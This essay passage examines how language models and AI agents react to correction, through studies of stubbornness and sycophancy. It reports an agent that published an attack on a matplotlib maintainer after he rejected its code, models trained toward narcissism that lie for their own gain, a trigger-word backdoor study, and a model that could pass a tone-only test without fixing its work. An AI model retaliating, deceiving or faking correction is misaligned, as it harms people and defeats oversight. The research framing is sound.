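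Byrnes's pessimist has a stronger objection about changing the agent's motives. Suppose engineers correct the agent's sense of right and wrong by labelling its actions good or bad. If they never stop, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the engineers meant. For instance, judges might label a plan "good" because they don't understand it. If the engineers stop, the agent will go on learning, and its old lessons may lose their meaning as its concepts change. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and has no solution.

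Great ability also makes it harder to recognise a bad reaction to correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the agent's results are wrong. Ana detects 80% of the wrong ones, but she also objects to 5% of the correct ones. When she objects, the chance that the result is wrong is only

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

So even an agent with no vanity should initially think Ana is probably mistaken. It should still check, because a 14% chance of being wrong is far above the usual 1% and checking takes little effort. If it always dismissed her without checking, it would be right about 86% of the time, and people who couldn't follow its work might mistake its arrogance for good judgement.

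### What language models do when someone contradicts them

Researchers can already study how language models respond to correction, but the results are hard to interpret. These models learn largely by predicting human writing, which is full of people responding to criticism by defending bad arguments, insulting their critics and complaining about unfair treatment. A model can therefore produce a wounded reply even if it has no motivation to gain anyone's respect.

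An early example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted to a user in February 2023 that the year was still 2022. When he corrected it, the chatbot told him that he had not been a good user. We would suspect wounded pride in a person who said this, but the chatbot may just have continued the quarrel the way quarrels usually go.

Controlled experiments have since found that models are sometimes stubborn and sometimes give in. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told each model what a second, made-up model had answered and how often it was supposedly right. On some trials the first model could see its own earlier answer, and on others the researchers had covered it with "xx".

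The main test model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its earlier choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When the advice contradicted that choice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer, even when it had received no new information.

Yet the model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues compared its change in confidence with the change that probability theory recommends. With its earlier answer hidden, opposing advice moved it about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it only slightly too far. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. It should still be about 63% sure:

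(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

If the model's confidence instead falls 2.6 times as far, it drops to about 36% and the model switches to the other answer. When the model could see its earlier answer, it still weighted opposing advice about twice as heavily as it should have, but its extra confidence in that answer hid much of the effect.

These results don't resemble narcissism much. The model's attachment to its own answer looks like the dismissal that the metacognitive model predicts, but it gave contrary advice too much weight, while a narcissistic person would be expected to give it too little. The model could also recognise a plain mistake. In a separate task about even numbers, it changed the answer it saw 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, but only 8.8% of the time when the answer was its own.

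A desire for approval doesn't fully explain why the model gave in either, because the advice came from another model, not from a person it might want to please. Who is speaking does seem to matter, though. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted a conflicting answer more often when a user offered it as a follow-up than when the models judged the two answers side by side. This is close to what an approval-seeking agent would do. But developers train models on people's ratings of their replies, so a model could learn to give in to users without caring what they think of it.

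Models also seem less likely than people to answer a personal attack with one of their own, at least in political debate. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) took 97 attacks on a candidate's character from American presidential debates and had five models write replies. The candidates had answered 32% of the attacks by attacking the opponent's character. The models did so 15% of the time when prompted as generic debaters and 17% when told to play the candidate.

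The models differed widely around these averages. When playing a generic debater, GPT 4.1 mini counterattacked 3% of the time and Gemini 3.0 Pro 24%. Gajewska and colleagues credit safety training for the models' restraint, which is plausible, but they didn't test versions without it. They also compared the models with presidential candidates, who are unusually combative.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

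In February 2026, an AI agent reacted badly to having its code rejected (Willison, 2026). The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online through its own accounts. Using the account crabby-rathbun, it submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library for Python. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the submission, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

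404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post. In the post, the agent says that Shambaugh closed its submission not because "it was wrong" but because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome. It also accuses him of "gatekeeping".

The agent had a point about the facts. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The rejection was therefore closer to an instruction than to a report of an error. The agent's complaint of unfair treatment fits the entitlement account, and its personal attack fits threatened egotism.

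The project later also found a technical reason to reject the code, because the improvement was fragile and depended too much on the machine running it. Shambaugh says they wouldn't have merged it anyway. If he had given only the technical reason at the start, the case would have been a better test of how the agent responds to being wrong.

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and published the file that set its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, he says he neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, and that he told the agent to act more professionally when it reported negative feedback. The agent then published an apology, but the attack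 stayed online.

We can't be sure the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without direction, 20% that its operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. He notes that all the activity, from the submission to the apology, took place in one continuous 59-hour stretch, and he thinks the agent produced the long posts too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand. But nobody has verified the operator's story or the personality file.

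Even if the agent did act alone, the personality file can explain its behavior without a status drive. A language model playing a proud programmer who never backs down has plenty of angry posts about rejected code to imitate, and the agent may have done so without wanting respect. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator says he doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own role.

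Imitated narcissistic rage can damage a person's reputation as much as real rage. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

### Narcissism scores and narcissistic training

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) had 22 language models complete 11 personality questionnaires in Russian. Most models scored high on hostility, especially suspicion. But on a different questionnaire, the models' lowest average score was for vigilance, a measure of distrust of other people. A suspicious person should score high on both. Fedorinina and colleagues warn that the answers may reflect common patterns in language rather than psychological traits.

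A model's score can also change sharply with its prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports on a model trained to behave unsafely when a made-up word appeared in its instructions. The model scored low on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy without the word, but near the top of the scale on all three with it. A single questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under other instructions.

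Training a model on questionnaire answers can also change how it behaves. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained seven models to give the most narcissistic answers to the 40 items of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. They then gave each model three chances to tell a lie that would benefit it at someone else's expense. The trained models lied 1.62 times on average, compared with 1.03 before training. They also told the truth less often when it would help the other person, 1.81 times out of three instead of 2.41.

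The questionnaire has no items about lying in such games, so training on 40 answers changed behaviour that the answers didn't cover. The most likely reason is that the models had already learned from human writing how narcissistic people behave, and the training made them act that way. On a separate questionnaire, the trained models scored slightly higher on Machiavellianism (3.81 out of 5) than on narcissism (3.69), so the result was not purely narcissistic.

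Lulla and colleagues think that the lying mirrors a link they found in people, but for narcissism, their evidence from people is weak. They used a range of tests, including the lying game, to predict how narcissistic 277 people were. For people left out of the analysis, the predictions were no better than assuming that everyone was averagely narcissistic. They also didn't test how the trained models reacted to correction, so we don't know whether a model trained this way would attack Ana, dismiss her or give in.

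### Security that doesn't depend on approval

Some developers are trying to train a healthier response. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and act, says that Claude's psychological security should come from its own values and intentions rather than depend on approval, performance or avoiding mistakes. It also calls for Claude to take responsibility for its mistakes without punishing itself for them. Security of this kind closely resembles the sense of worth independent of rank that seems to keep human ambition healthy.

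*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes two ways a model can respond badly when a user keeps rejecting its work. It can become self-abasing and apologise over and over or give up, which resembles vulnerable narcissism. It can also turn hostile and insult the user, which resembles narcissistic rage. A composed model would address the criticism, correct its work or calmly set a boundary.

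Training a model to respond calmly to criticism is easier than getting it to learn from the criticism. A model could thank Ana politely, promise to look into the duplicates and leave the 20% figure unchanged. It would still pass a test that scored only its tone.

Some evidence suggests that training can make a model less narcissistic. When Lulla and colleagues reversed the answers in their training data, the resulting models scored lower than untrained ones on a combined measure of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy (1.89 against 2.73). But a model that denies being special isn't necessarily secure, and may give in even more readily. The studies by Kumaran, Gajewska, Fedorinina and Lulla used other companies' models, so they can't show whether Anthropic's approach works on Claude.

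A direct test would be to give a model both correct and mistaken complaints about its work, from both admiring and contemptuous users. If the model's security doesn't depend on approval, it should revise its work only when the complaint is correct, whether the user is admiring or contemptuous.
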